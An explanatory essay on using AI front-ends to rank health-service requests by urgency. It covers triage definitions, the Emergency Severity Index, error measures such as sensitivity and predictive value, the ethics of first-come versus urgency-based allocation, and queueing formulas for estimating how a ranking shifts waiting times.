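# Urgency triage by AI systems: deciding when to use it and how to audit it

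## What urgency triage is and how its errors are counted

Triage means sorting people by urgency when a service cannot attend to all of them at once. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and the practice dates from the French revolutionary wars of the 1790s. Civilian hospitals adopted it much later. Australia's first system appeared at a Melbourne hospital in the 1970s, according to the Department of Health and Aged Care's *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024). In emergency departments, a nurse usually does the sorting. Software makes the first estimate in other settings, and increasingly in emergency departments too.

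Suppose that at eight on a Monday morning, a general practice has messages from sixty people who have written since Friday, and the two clinicians on duty will need until mid-afternoon to answer them all. Most concern repeat prescriptions, sore throats and test results. The forty-first is from a man whose left arm has felt heavy since he woke up and who would like an appointment some time this week. If the clinicians worked in order of arrival, they would reach him after lunch, but software reads each message as it comes in, estimates how urgent it is, and moves his to the top.

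That software is a front-end, the program that first receives a request and determines where it goes and how soon. Some front-ends only order a queue, so everyone still reaches the same staff. Others send people to different services, such as a pharmacy, a clinic or an emergency department. A front-end may also turn people away with self-care advice. One product can do all of this, as the triage tool in the NHS App does. That tool is due to reach every user of the app by April 2028, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*.

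The same wrong guess is more dangerous in some of these roles than in others. If the front-end only orders a queue, a clinician will still read the man's message, but late. If it sends him to a pharmacy, he depends on the pharmacist to notice the problem. If it tells him to rest the arm, nobody at the practice looks at his case again unless he writes back.

A service without a front-end still sorts patients. Basu (2026) points out in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* that if a service with limited capacity refused to sort, it would in effect favour whoever arrived first or shouted loudest.

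### Urgency, severity, need and benefit

Urgency is how much worse a person's outcome becomes for each unit of time they wait. A little notation helps to keep it apart from its neighbours. Put outcomes on a scale from 0 (death) to 100 (full health), and let B(t) be the outcome a person can expect if care starts after t hours. Then:

- urgency over a wait of t hours is (B(0) − B(t)) / t, the average loss per hour;
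- severity is how far below 100 the person is now;
- expected benefit is the difference between immediate care and no care at all.

Two patients, scored here with invented numbers, show how urgency differs from severity and benefit. A woman has advanced lung disease that has not changed for months. A new treatment would raise her score from 35 to 45, whether she starts it today or next Monday. Her condition is grave and the benefit is 10 points, but her urgency over the week is zero. A man with diabetes has let his blood sugar fall so low that he no longer responds. Intravenous glucose would bring him back to 90 if given now, but an hour's delay might leave him at 50. His urgency is 40 points an hour, though he may well go home the same day. If the front-end ranked these two patients by long-term illness, it would put the woman first.

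Urgency can be high even when the patient is hardly ill yet. Barra, Broqvist and colleagues (2019), in *Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion*, give the example of a slight bite from a rabid dog, after which death is almost certain without preventive treatment.

A patient can decline quickly without being an urgent case in this sense. If a patient is dying and no treatment can alter that, B(t) is flat, because care in an hour achieves as much as care now. Relief of pain can still be urgent when cure is impossible, because the Australian definition of urgency covers further suffering as well as deterioration. Provided late care is no worse than none, a person cannot lose more by waiting than they stood to gain from immediate care. They may lose much less, since a month's delay may barely reduce the large benefit of a hip replacement.

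The slope need not be constant either. *Minimizing patients total clinical condition deterioration in operating theatre departments* describes scheduling research in which deterioration is a linear function of waiting time, so one number captures a patient's urgency. Many emergencies are more like a deadline. A twisted testicle can be saved only within the first several hours, so the harm from waiting another hour depends on how many have already passed.

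Need has the least settled meaning of these words. Barra and colleagues report that some writers equate it with severity, others with capacity to benefit, and that a combination of both may be more plausible. *Indeterminacy and the principle of need* treats need as a shortfall from whatever matters, and counts at least five interpretations in health care alone. Official and scholarly sources also disagree about urgency. Hadorn (2000), in *Setting Priorities for Waiting Lists*, defines it by severity, expected benefit and the natural course of the condition, and then treats need as equivalent to urgency. The national principles discussed in *Needs assessment in long-term care* instead treat urgency as part of severity. This is a practical problem for anyone commissioning a front-end, because a contract that asks for ranking "by need" could describe several systems that would put the same two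 patients in opposite orders.

Priority is a patient's place in the queue. In *A model to prioritize access to elective surgery*, urgency depends only on the patient's clinical condition, while priority also rises as the patient waits. Estimating urgency on arrival therefore does not by itself determine who goes next.

### The Emergency Severity Index

Most US emergency departments sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel began to develop in 1998. It has five levels, from I (most urgent) to V (least), and a nurse assigns one by answering up to four questions in a fixed order. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) sets out the questions.

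The nurse first asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, a shock to the heart or an emergency drug. If so, the nurse assigns level I and asks no further questions. Even an urgent scan does not count, because it is a diagnostic test.

If the answer is no, the nurse asks whether the patient is at high risk of getting worse, newly confused or drowsy, or in severe pain or distress. Any of these can mean level II. A pain score of 7 out of 10 or more prompts the nurse to consider level II but does not require it. For example, a patient with pain of 10 out of 10 from a kidney stone cannot wait, but a patient with the same score from an injured limb can wait with ice and painkillers, as long as circulation and nerves are intact.

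For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the department will use before it can discharge, admit or transfer the patient. Two or more mean level III, one means level IV and none means level V. The nurse counts kinds, not individual tests, so a blood count and a urine test are one resource (laboratory work), while a blood count and a chest X-ray are two.

The nurse checks vital signs last, and should reconsider the triage level if an adult has a heart rate above 100, takes more than 20 breaths a minute or has blood oxygen below 92%. The handbook gives the example of a 28-year-old with abdominal pain whose last period was eight weeks ago. Based on resources alone, she is level III. Her heart rate of 120 and low blood pressure move her to level II, since she may be bleeding internally from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy.

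| Level | What leads to it | Example from the handbook |
|---|---|---|
| I | Needs an immediate lifesaving intervention | Severe allergic reaction (anaphylaxis) |
| II | High risk, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Health worker just pricked by a used needle |
| III | Stable; two or more kinds of resource | 22-year-old with pain in the lower right abdomen |
| IV | Stable; one kind of resource | 19-year-old with a sore throat who needs a culture |
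| V | Stable; no resources | 42-year-old who has lost an inhaler and has no symptoms |

ESI levels I and II rank patients by risk, but levels III to V rank them by expected workload. A level III patient will keep the department busier than a level V patient but will not necessarily suffer more from an hour's wait. Software that reproduced ESI levels perfectly would therefore estimate urgency only at levels I and II. The index also gives no time limits, whereas the Australasian Triage Scale sets a maximum wait for each of its five categories: immediate care, then 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes.

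Both systems require the nurse to ignore how crowded the department is, because the number of people waiting does not change how long a patient can safely wait. The handbook says it is dangerous, though not uncommon, for colleagues to press for a less urgent level because beds are short.

### Counting the errors

A triage decision can rank a person as less urgent than they are, which is called undertriage, or as more urgent, which is called overtriage. According to the Department of Health and Aged Care's kit, undertriage endangers the patient, and overtriage endangers the others in the waiting room.

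We can count such errors by simplifying the ranking to a flag. Suppose 100 people contact a service, 20 are truly urgent, and the front-end flags 24.

| | Truly urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The 4 urgent people without a flag are the undertriaged, and the 8 non-urgent people with one are the overtriaged. The usual measures are all ratios taken from this table:

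- Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that the system flags: 16 out of 20, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it leaves unflagged: 72 out of 80, or 90%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly urgent: 16 out of 24, or 67%.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns, which group people by their actual urgency. Positive predictive value is calculated across the top row, which contains the people with a flag that staff can see.

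"The undertriage rate" is ambiguous unless its denominator is stated. In this example, it could be 4% (of everyone), 20% (of the urgent) or about 5% (of those without a flag). A vendor could quote the first figure and a patients' group the second, and both would be correct. The gap is just as wide in real data. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* that 3.3% of all visits were undertriaged, although about a third of critically ill patients had received level III or lower.

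The table depends on two decisions that it does not show. The first is which reference label defines "truly urgent", meaning the judgment or outcome used to score the system. A label is needed because no one can directly observe what an extra hour's wait would have done to a patient whom staff saw at once. The second is where to divide a five-level scale into flagged and not flagged. If levels I and II both count as flagged, assigning level II to a patient who belonged in level I does not count as an error.

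### Scores: AUC and calibration

Most front-ends compute a score and raise a flag when it passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more urgent cases but produces more false alarms, so sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold as well as the software. AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen urgent case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-urgent one. Suppose two urgent people score 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-urgent people score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The urgent person scores higher in five of the six possible urgent/non-urgent pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving every score doesn't change the AUC.

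Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the events occur. If a front-end gives 100 people a risk of 20%, about 20 of them should turn out to be urgent; if only 5 do, it overstates the risk fourfold. Good calibration does not guarantee a useful ranking. In the service above, where 20 people in 100 are urgent, software that assigned everyone a risk of 20% would be perfectly calibrated overall but have an AUC of 0.5. A front-end that only orders one queue by risk can work with badly scaled scores, but one that sends people home when their risk is below 1% needs well-calibrated scores because it compares each one with a fixed threshold.

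### When urgent cases are rare

A far better system than the one in the table might have a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 97%. If 10,000 people write to a health app and 1% of them, or 100 people, are truly urgent, it would flag 97 of the 100. It would also flag 3% of the other 9,900, which is 297 people. Only 97 of the 394 flags would be correct, a positive predictive value of about 25%.

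Nothing has gone wrong with the software. The non-urgent group is 99 times larger, so a small error rate in it outweighs a high success rate among the urgent. With p for the share of people who are truly urgent:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The same system gives very different results as p changes:

| Truly urgent, of 10,000 people | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
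|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,940 | 240 | 89% |
| 500 (5%) | 485 | 285 | 63% |
| 100 (1%) | 97 | 297 | 25% |
| 10 (0.1%) | about 10 | about 300 | 3% |

When few cases are urgent, a more sensitive system barely improves the positive predictive value. If 1% of cases are urgent, raising sensitivity from 97% to 100% leaves it at 25%, while raising specificity to 99.7% brings it to 77%.

Whether 297 false alarms are too many depends on what a flag triggers. If each flag sends an ambulance, they are far too many. If a nurse just opens the flagged messages first, the nurse will find 97 of the 100 urgent people in the first 394 messages, compared with about four in a random 394. A buyer cannot assume that the 89% from a trial in a busy emergency department will hold for an app whose users mostly have colds.

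## Deciding whether to serve people in order of urgency

A medical practice whose software estimates urgency well could still answer messages in order of arrival. Whether it should depart from that order is a moral question, and most writing on it concerns organs, ventilators and intensive-care beds. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, assess eight simple rules for allocating such resources. They call a rule insufficient if it leaves out something that matters, and flawed if it lets something irrelevant count. They accept that an insufficient rule can be part of a good combination of rules, but would exclude a flawed one altogether.

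They exclude "first come, first served" and "sickest first", but US emergency departments combine the two. *Triage in Medicine, Part I* (Iserson and Moskop, 2007) describes departments that treat the most urgent cases first and the rest in order of arrival. The approaches differ because waiting rooms and transplant lists face different kinds of scarcity.

### The rival rules

John and Millum (2020) argue in *First Come, First Served?* that a longer wait does not by itself give anyone a stronger claim, even though people feel strongly about their place in a queue. If people start queuing outside a depot before the government has decided how to distribute a scarce flu drug, the government is not obliged to serve them in that order. John and Millum instead defend serving people in order of arrival for its practical effects. Staff can begin with the first person to arrive, they need to know almost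 nothing about anyone, and a doctor cannot move a friend ahead of other patients.

Serving people in order of arrival also spreads the waiting more evenly. In one of John and Millum's examples, two patients a day join a list for an organ and one organ a day becomes available. In order of arrival, the first six patients wait 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 days. If the third and fifth patients swap places, the waits become 0, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 3. The total is nine days either way, but the waits are less equal after the swap, with squared differences from the average adding up to 9.5 instead of 5.5. This argument depends on all the patients being equally urgent, meaning that a day's wait harms each of them the same amount. John and Millum accept that it weakens as the harm varies more between patients and as staff learn more about that harm.

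The main objection to serving people in order of arrival, made by Persad and colleagues, is that it favours those who hear about a service early, travel quickly, and can queue without losing pay or leaving children alone. Moving the queue online does not remove the problem. In *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks*, Hersch and Rowe mention a daycare centre that emailed parents at an unpredictable time to say that holiday places were open, and parents who worked at a computer got them. John and Millum reply that a service can correct for some of this, for instance by helping people who struggle with the system, and that the rich can game lotteries too.

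A lottery needs even less information than a queue and is hard to corrupt. It also stops trivial differences between people from deciding who gets treated, but it ignores large differences too. Persad and colleagues think it is inappropriate to hold a lottery between someone who could gain 40 years of life and someone who could gain four months. Members of the public who deliberated about ventilators for *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* also rejected a lottery as inappropriate where lives were at stake. They preferred first come, first served, but then began to worry that people with better access to a hospital would get there sooner.

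Serving the most urgent first is the oldest of the formal rules. Dominique-Jean Larrey, Napoleon's chief surgeon, wrote in his memoir of the 1812 campaign that the dangerously wounded should come first, whatever their rank, because they, unlike the others, could not wait. Persad and colleagues object that the rule is based only on how ill people are now. If a surgeon gives the one available liver to an acutely ill patient, a healthier patient with a progressive disease may be worse off when their own liver fails later. They also object that "sickest first" ignores how much treatment will help. This second objection is weaker when urgency means loss per hour, because that measure already depends on what treatment can achieve.

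The public favors the rule more than these philosophers do. *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources* reports a Jordanian survey of 754 people in which 48.5% chose "sickest first" as the most important principle for organ transplants, the case in which Persad and colleagues find it least defensible.

Under the last rule, those who stand to gain most go first. A surgical manual from the First World War, quoted by Iserson and Moskop, applied it to a hospital with 300 or 400 beds that suddenly received 1,000 wounded. One man who urgently needed a long operation might have to wait, because surgeons could care for a dozen others in the same time. The rule makes the most of limited staff, but it doesn't determine how to spread the benefit, and its results depend heavily on whose benefit counts. In 1943, US military doctors in North Africa gave their first penicillin to soldiers with gonorrhoea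 rather than those with infected wounds, because the soldiers with gonorrhoea could return to duty.

### Why it matters whether everyone gets served

Hersch and Rowe distinguish scarcity, where some people will never get the good, from a bottleneck, where everyone will get it but not at once. Most of this literature treats these as the same. They write about people with equal claims, and recommend a lottery in scarcity and a queue in a bottleneck. The distinction is just as useful when claims differ.

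Suppose, again with invented scores, that a man with a painful hip would gain 30 points from an injection at any time this month, while a woman on the third day of a shingles rash would gain 8 points from antiviral tablets today but nothing from tomorrow on. If the practice could only ever treat one of them, it would do more good by treating the man. If it has one appointment today and another tomorrow, seeing the woman first gives 38 points in total, compared with 30 for seeing the man first. When the practice can treat both patients but only one today, the smaller but more urgent benefit should go first, because the larger one will still be available tomorrow.

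This is why the emergency department and the transplant list need different rules. Emergency staff will see everyone who stays. Persad and colleagues list among the advantages of "sickest first" that it "makes sense in temporary scarcity". They developed their own preferred system, which gives priority to people who have not yet lived a full life, for life-saving treatments that are persistently scarce.

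In practice, services mix rules. The US transplant system awards kidney patients points for time on the list as well as for medical factors. *Lottery or Triage?* summarises widely cited advice from the COVID-19 pandemic, which was to maximise benefit and draw lots between patients with similar prognoses. For a front-end, the most natural mixture is the one emergency departments use, with a few bands of urgency and arrival order inside each band. No realistic system is accurate enough for the difference between scores of 0.412 and 0.409 to mean anything. Sorting the whole list by score, which software makes tempting, would still put the patient with 0.412 first, even if the other wrote three hours earlier, and would lose the even spread of waiting that arrival order provides.

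### What is scarce behind a front-end

The front-end can answer sixty people, or sixty thousand, at once. If people need only its answer, nobody has to wait, so there is no need to rank them. For example, a chatbot that explains how to take a course of antibiotics does not need to answer one person before another. Iserson and Moskop write that hospitals do not need triage when they have the resources to meet every patient's needs without delay.

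The queue usually forms behind the software, for something the software cannot copy.

| What runs short | What a low rank costs | Rule that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; software answers everyone at once | Nothing | No ranking |
| Staff time, where staff clear the list every day | Some hours | Urgency bands, then arrival order |
| Places that will never go round, such as a fixed number of therapy courses | Possibly the place itself | Expected benefit, with a lottery between similar claims |
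| Costly computation | Some seconds, or a less thorough answer | Whoever gains most from the better answer |

A company may run a fast AI model for most questions and a slower one that is more expensive to run for difficult ones. Which questions go to the slower model should depend on how much its answer would improve on the quick one. Ranking questions by urgency when the slower model is busy would rarely help, because a delay of twenty seconds hardly ever changes anyone's outcome. A long, complicated question about interacting drugs might deserve the slower model even if the person is in no hurry. A person who describes crushing chest pain needs an ambulance, and the faster model can tell them so immediately.

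Staff time and fixed places are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. Hersch and Rowe note that some queues refill as fast as they empty. If a clinic receives ten referrals a week and can take eight, its list grows by two a week, and under a strict urgency ranking the people at the bottom may never reach the top. If they never do, the ranking has decided who gets treated at all, even though the clinic will describe this as a long wait. The same is true when a front-end sends people with minor problems elsewhere. Some emergency departments do this when patients arrive, and critics quoted by Iserson and Moskop call the practice morally and medically perilous.

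### Four conditions to check

Ranking by urgency is worth considering when all of the following are true. A service can check each one before it buys anything.

1. Something is scarce, and people wait for it. The service should measure the time between each message and the first action by a member of staff, hour by hour, over several ordinary weeks. If staff answer nearly everything within ten minutes, reordering the list will help almost nobody. According to the Nuffield Trust's *Questions of fairness*, prioritising is relatively uncomplicated when waits are short and becomes a pressing question when they are long.

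2. Waiting harms some people much more than others, over the wait that actually occurs. A day's delay matters for a suspected stroke and not for a repeat prescription, so a general practice easily passes. Other services may not. Haustein and Jox (2024), in *Allocation of Treatment Slots in Elective Mental Health Care*, describe a psychiatric day hospital where all eligible patients have roughly equal claims. There, an urgency score would mostly add noise. Haustein and Jox also doubt that such a hospital should use arrival order, and they propose "last come, first served" instead. Filleul and Racine (2025), in *Envisioning a Living Ethics Approach to the Allocation of Scarce Resources*, call the idea original but object that it shares the difficulties of other rules that experts deduce from principles.

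3. Staff or software can tell urgency from what people say. Iserson and Moskop make it part of the definition of triage that a health worker assesses each patient, usually with a brief examination. A front-end has only a message, perhaps with some answers to follow-up questions. One cheap check is to give experienced clinicians a few hundred old messages, hide what happened next, and ask them to pick out the urgent ones. If they do little better than chance, the burden is on the vendor to show that its software finds something they cannot. Ranking on a worthless score amounts to a lottery, and one that the people in it do not know they have entered.

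4. Those who move back can bear the delay. When the man with the heavy arm goes to the top of the list, forty people each wait a few minutes longer, and it is hard to imagine any of them objecting. If half the list moves ahead of the other half, the delay is much longer. It is not only a matter of inconvenience either. Moskop and Iserson (2007), in *Triage in Medicine, Part II*, say that the wait can be a time of pain and can raise the risk of complications. Some of those at the back will also be urgent people whom the front-end has missed. A service can protect both groups with a maximum wait for every band, after which a person moves up regardless of score.

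A service is most likely to skip the fourth condition, because reports of front-end trials usually cover only what happened to the people the front-end flagged.

### Objections and replies

Most people who write to a service have not agreed to let software judge how urgent their needs are, but triage nurses don't ask permission either. Moskop and Iserson count autonomy among the values that triage generally disregards, because staff assign patients to categories without consulting them. Doctors interviewed for *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* accepted this and said that a patient's autonomy must give way to social justice when resources are scarce. Part of the reason is that refusing triage affects other people, since anyone who refuses still needs a place in the queue and will be placed ahead of somebody else.

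Moskop and Iserson also report an argument from hypothetical consent, which the ethicist Gerald Winslow based on the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice. People who did not know which patient they were going to be would choose triage, because it lowers the chance of the worst outcome, death. Rawls meant his theory for the basic institutions of a society, so it may not extend to triage. Even if it does, it supports using the message that a person sent to get help but does not clearly justify inferring distress from their typing speed or purchases, which they would not expect a doctor's surgery to look at. For the message itself, telling people plainly that software will sort it is a modest way to respect their autonomy. *Emergency department triage*, an ethical analysis, likewise recommends good communication when there is no time for much else.

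A more serious objection is that ranking may disadvantage people who play down their distress. Arrival order doesn't depend on how people describe their symptoms. If the man with the heavy arm had written only that he felt a bit off, a front-end might have moved him from forty-first to fifty-fifth, leaving him worse off than arrival order would have. Basu considers sorting legitimate only insofar as it tracks need, and he worries about software that treats a patient's ability to describe her illness in familiar language as a sign of how ill she is.

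Zoe Rog is a GP in Cheshire whose practice has about 14,000 patients and reviews their requests through an online triage system. In *Total triage as an antidote to selfish patients*, she writes that the system lets staff spot people who don't like to bother anyone and may be playing down serious symptoms. That is one doctor's impression after a few months, and the staff were reading the requests themselves. Still, it shows that a front-end should look for understated symptoms. A new heaviness in one arm is alarming however mildly a patient describes it, so the ranking should depend on the facts in the message and give little weight to its tone. When a message contains hardly any facts, the safe response is to ask a question and keep the person's place in the queue until they answer.

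The opposite worry is that ranking by urgency rewards people who exaggerate or complain loudly. Rog describes patients who, when asked follow-up questions, enthusiastically claimed alarming symptoms that they did not have. But queues also favor pushy people. Persad and colleagues quote New York State planners who feared that in a flu pandemic the people able to push to the front of the line would be the ones to get vaccinated. Receptionists also give way to angry callers. A service that ranks messages with software can at least test for this problem by adding a paragraph of complaint, with no new symptoms, to an old message and checking that its rank does not change. Lies about symptoms are harder to deal with, whether people or software do the sorting.

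Staff may also lose the skill of sorting if they no longer do it. Moskop and Iserson say that clinical experience prepares triage officers better than formal training does, especially for disasters. A new nurse who opens a list with the sickest patients already at the top gets little practice at finding them, and will need that skill when the software fails or overlooks someone. A service can maintain the skill by giving staff an unsorted batch of messages every week and having them rank it before they see the software's order. This takes an hour or so, and the disagreements show where either the nurse or the software is going wrong.

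Finally, triage can serve as an excuse for having too few staff. If it reliably finds the worst cases, the scandals stop and much of the pressure to hire goes away, because people who wait three weeks with a painful but harmless condition rarely make the news. One doctor who commented under Rog's article blamed the shortage on a decade of government neglect. Young, a legal scholar, sees a tension between queues and rights, since a person with a right to health care may in practice have only a place on a list.

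Persad and colleagues say that, for health care as a whole, reducing waste and increasing spending must come before their own allocation system. But if a practice refused to rank its messages until it had enough doctors, the man with the heavy arm would have to wait in the meantime. The better answer is to make the shortage visible by publishing how long people in each band waited and how many waited longer than the maximum. The front-end then produces evidence every week for hiring more staff.

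### The alternatives

Ranking only moves waiting from some people to others, whereas extra capacity can shorten the wait for everyone. If two clinicians need until mid-afternoon to clear the Monday list, adding another would cut the time by a third, and would help people the software misjudges as much as those it gets right. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making (2023)* argues mathematically that if a service benefits most of the people who receive it, serving two people does more good than working hard to identify the one who would benefit most. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off (2025)* compares better prediction with more capacity to screen people, and also concludes that prediction is not always the most important factor. Both papers are about who receives help, not who receives it first, so they apply most directly when the number of places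 is fixed. Even so, a buyer should ask how many nursing hours the price of the software would pay for.

More staff will not abolish the queue on a Monday morning, however, and the man at number forty-one would still be behind forty others.

A second option is to ask people directly. A form can ask everyone a few questions: did this start suddenly, is it getting worse, can it wait until tomorrow? People can see what the service is asking and why, which answers much of the objection about consent. But they may not know whether their problem can wait. The man with the heavy arm asked for an appointment some time this week, so he would presumably have said that it could. His answers about what he could observe would have shown that his case was urgent. Asking works best as a first step, before the system infers anything.

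A service can also tell people how long the wait is and let them decide whether to stay. Anunrojwong, Iyer and Manshadi (2020), in *Information Design for Congested Social Services*, model a single queue that serves people in order of arrival. High-need users have nowhere else to go and always join. Low-need users have an acceptable alternative and leave if they expect a long wait. Only the provider sees the length of the queue, and it chooses what to reveal. A simple recommendation to join or leave, based only on that length and not on any inference about individual users, can make both groups better off than either full information or none, as long as the population is a real mixture of the two. When there are enough high-need users, the result can be as good as if the provider knew each person's level of need and could turn people away.

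The model assumes, though, that people know which type they are. That is reasonable for roads and public housing, two of the paper's examples. But in medicine, some people in danger think they are fine, and a notice about a four-hour wait might have persuaded the man with the heavy arm to try again on Thursday.

The last alternative is to give everybody one fast check, such as the rapid electrocardiogram that emergency departments give to patients with chest pain. This suits services where one danger matters most and a quick test can detect it. A general practice has no such test, but a clinician could skim every message before answering any. At thirty seconds each, sixty messages take half an hour, so a clinician who starts at eight will have read the message about the heavy arm by half past. For a practice of that size, software would save at most that half hour, and the clinician's skim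 might well be more accurate. An app that receives 10,000 messages a day would need about 83 hours of clinicians' time each day to do the same.

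## Calculating what a ranking does to waiting times

Before buying triage software, a service can estimate how long the people ranked last would wait and judge whether they could bear the delay. It needs to know how many people arrive per hour, how many its staff can serve per hour, what share are urgent, and how often the software is wrong. The formulas come from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems* derived them in the 1950s for cases such as messages queuing for a crowded communication channel.

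### Two formulas

Suppose one counsellor answers everyone who writes to a small helpline. People arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and the front-end flags some of them as urgent. Each time the counsellor finishes a conversation, she takes the flagged person who has waited longest. She turns to the unflagged only when no flagged person is waiting, and she never breaks off one conversation to start another. The average waits are then:

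W1 = W0 / (1 − r1)

W2 = W0 / ((1 − r1)(1 − r))

- W1 is the average wait of flagged people and W2 that of unflagged people;
- r is the load, the share of the counsellor's time that all the conversations take up (arrivals per hour times average length in hours);
- r1 is the part of the load that comes from flagged people;
- W0 is the average time until the conversation in progress ends, counting zero if the counsellor is free.

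Virtamo's *Priority queues* derives both formulas. A flagged newcomer waits for the current conversation to end (W0) and then for the flagged people already in the queue, who on average represent r1 × W1 of work. So W1 = W0 + r1 × W1, which gives the first formula. An unflagged newcomer waits for everybody already there and for every flagged person who arrives in the meantime, which adds r1 × W2. Solving for W2 gives the second formula.

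Suppose the counsellor can finish 10 conversations an hour, 9 people arrive an hour, and 10% of them are urgent. Conversations average six minutes, and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short conversations and a few long ones. Under that distribution, a conversation in progress has on average another six minutes to run, however long it has already lasted. The counsellor is busy 90% of the time, so W0 is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 minutes. First come, first served gives everyone an average wait of W0 / (1 − r), or 54 minutes.

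If we add a front-end with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9, each hour it flags 0.81 of the 0.9 urgent people and, by mistake, 0.81 of the 8.1 others. That makes 1.62 flagged people an hour and an r1 of 0.162. Flagged people wait 5.4 / 0.838 = 6.4 minutes. Unflagged people wait ten times as long, 64.4 minutes, because W2 is always W1 divided by 1 − r.

The average wait for urgent people is sensitivity times the flagged wait, plus (1 − sensitivity) times the unflagged wait. Thompson and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) give this formula in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), a study of software that prioritises medical images. Here the average is 0.9 × 6.4 + 0.1 × 64.4 = 12.2 minutes, down from 54. But the one urgent person in ten whom the front-end misses waits 64.4 minutes, about ten minutes longer than with no triage.

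Those ten minutes are unavoidable in some form. Virtamo describes Leonard Kleinrock's theorem that if you multiply each group's average wait by its share of the load and add the results, the sum is the same whichever group goes first. So if conversations in both groups take equally long on average, the average wait across everybody stays at 54 minutes. Non-urgent people would wait 59.3 minutes even with a perfect front-end, and urgent people would wait 54 minutes if the front-end flagged people at random.

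This limit does not apply to extra capacity. If the counsellor could finish 11 conversations an hour instead of 10, everyone's average wait would fall to about 25 minutes with no ranking. The benefit of triage also depends on the load. With 5 arrivals an hour instead of 9, and the counsellor still finishing 10 conversations an hour, the average wait under first come, first served is 6 minutes, and the same front-end saves urgent people only 2.4 minutes. Thompson and colleagues likewise find that prioritising images helps most in a busy clinic with few radiologists.

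### Choosing a threshold

As the threshold falls, the urgent people whom the front-end still misses wait longer, because every false alarm puts a non-urgent person ahead of them. The table applies the formulas to four possible settings of one front-end, using invented but plausible accuracy figures, and gives waits in minutes.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged wait | Unflagged wait | Average urgent wait | Urgent people missed per 1,000 contacts |
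|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 5.9 | 58.6 | 21.7 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 6.4 | 64.4 | 12.2 | 10 |
| 0.98 | 0.60 | 9.2 | 91.9 | 10.8 | 2 |
| 0.995 | 0.30 | 15.7 | 157.2 | 16.4 | fewer than 1 |

The third row has the shortest average urgent wait, but by barely a minute over the second. The differences for some people are much larger. Per 1,000 contacts, moving from the second row to the third cuts the wait for eight urgent people from 64 minutes to 9. The two urgent people who are still missed wait 92 minutes, as do 540 people who are not urgent. Another 270 non-urgent people are moved ahead in the queue by mistake.

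Which row is better depends on how a 92-minute wait would affect the two people missed. If they would probably survive it, catching the other eight seems to justify their wait. If 92 minutes could kill someone who would survive an hour's wait, the average is a poor guide, and the service needs another way to protect unflagged people before it lowers the threshold. The answer also changes over the day. With 5 arrivals an hour, missed people wait only 7.8 minutes under the third row's setting, so a threshold that is reckless at busy times can be harmless when arrivals slow.

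The same peak appears in models of real products. The FDA has cleared more than 87 devices that flag medical images for early reading. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) models one that looks for a blocked large artery in the brain. In a moderately busy clinic, with a load of 0.8, patients with a blockage saved the most time when the device wrongly flagged about 20% of the other scans it read. Beyond that point their savings shrank. Meanwhile, the delay for patients with bleeding around the brain, which the device was not built to detect, grew from under 15 minutes to about 50. A buyer who calculates waits only for the condition a product targets will overlook these patients, who are also urgent.

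A front-end that upgrades many patients can also overcrowd the top urgency band. In the simulated outpatient department of *Agentic AI for Clinical Urgency Mapping and Queue Optimization* (2026), the software moved about 111 of 161 apparently low-urgency patients upwards. The high-urgency group grew from 36 people to about 178, all competing for the same doctors.

### What the formulas leave out

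No real service is this simple, and some of the differences matter more than others.

Splitting the same total capacity among several staff changes waiting times only modestly. Three counsellors who each average 18 minutes a conversation also finish 10 an hour together, and the wait under first come, first served is 49 minutes instead of 54. But Virtamo warns that the exact analysis extends to several staff only in special cases, such as when conversation lengths in every group follow the same exponential distribution.

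The assumption that people arrive at a steady rate is more dangerous. One extra person every two hours would raise the load from 0.90 to 0.95 and the average wait under first come, first served from 54 minutes to 114. At a load of 1 or more, the unflagged queue grows for as long as the load stays that high, and the formula for W2 no longer applies. Using the daily average arrival rate will therefore badly understate waits at the evening peak.

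An average is also a poor guide to the longest waits. In the example without triage, about one person in eight waits more than two hours. The formulas also assume that nobody gives up or gets worse while waiting. They allow urgent conversations to be longer than others, but the helpline figures assume equal average lengths. If urgent conversations are longer, serving urgent people first raises the overall average wait, because each person served early holds up the rest for longer. Finally, the results hold only if the front-end stays as accurate as measured. Anyone who successfully fakes urgency adds to r1 just as a false alarm does.

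### Harm per minute of staff time

A service with more than two kinds of request needs a rule for ordering them. The standard rule multiplies each kind's urgency (the loss per hour of waiting) by its rate of service, and serves the kind with the highest product first. *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?* (Sun, Argon and Ziya, 2022) traces proofs that this rule is optimal back to the 1950s, for cases where a given person loses the same amount with each hour of waiting.

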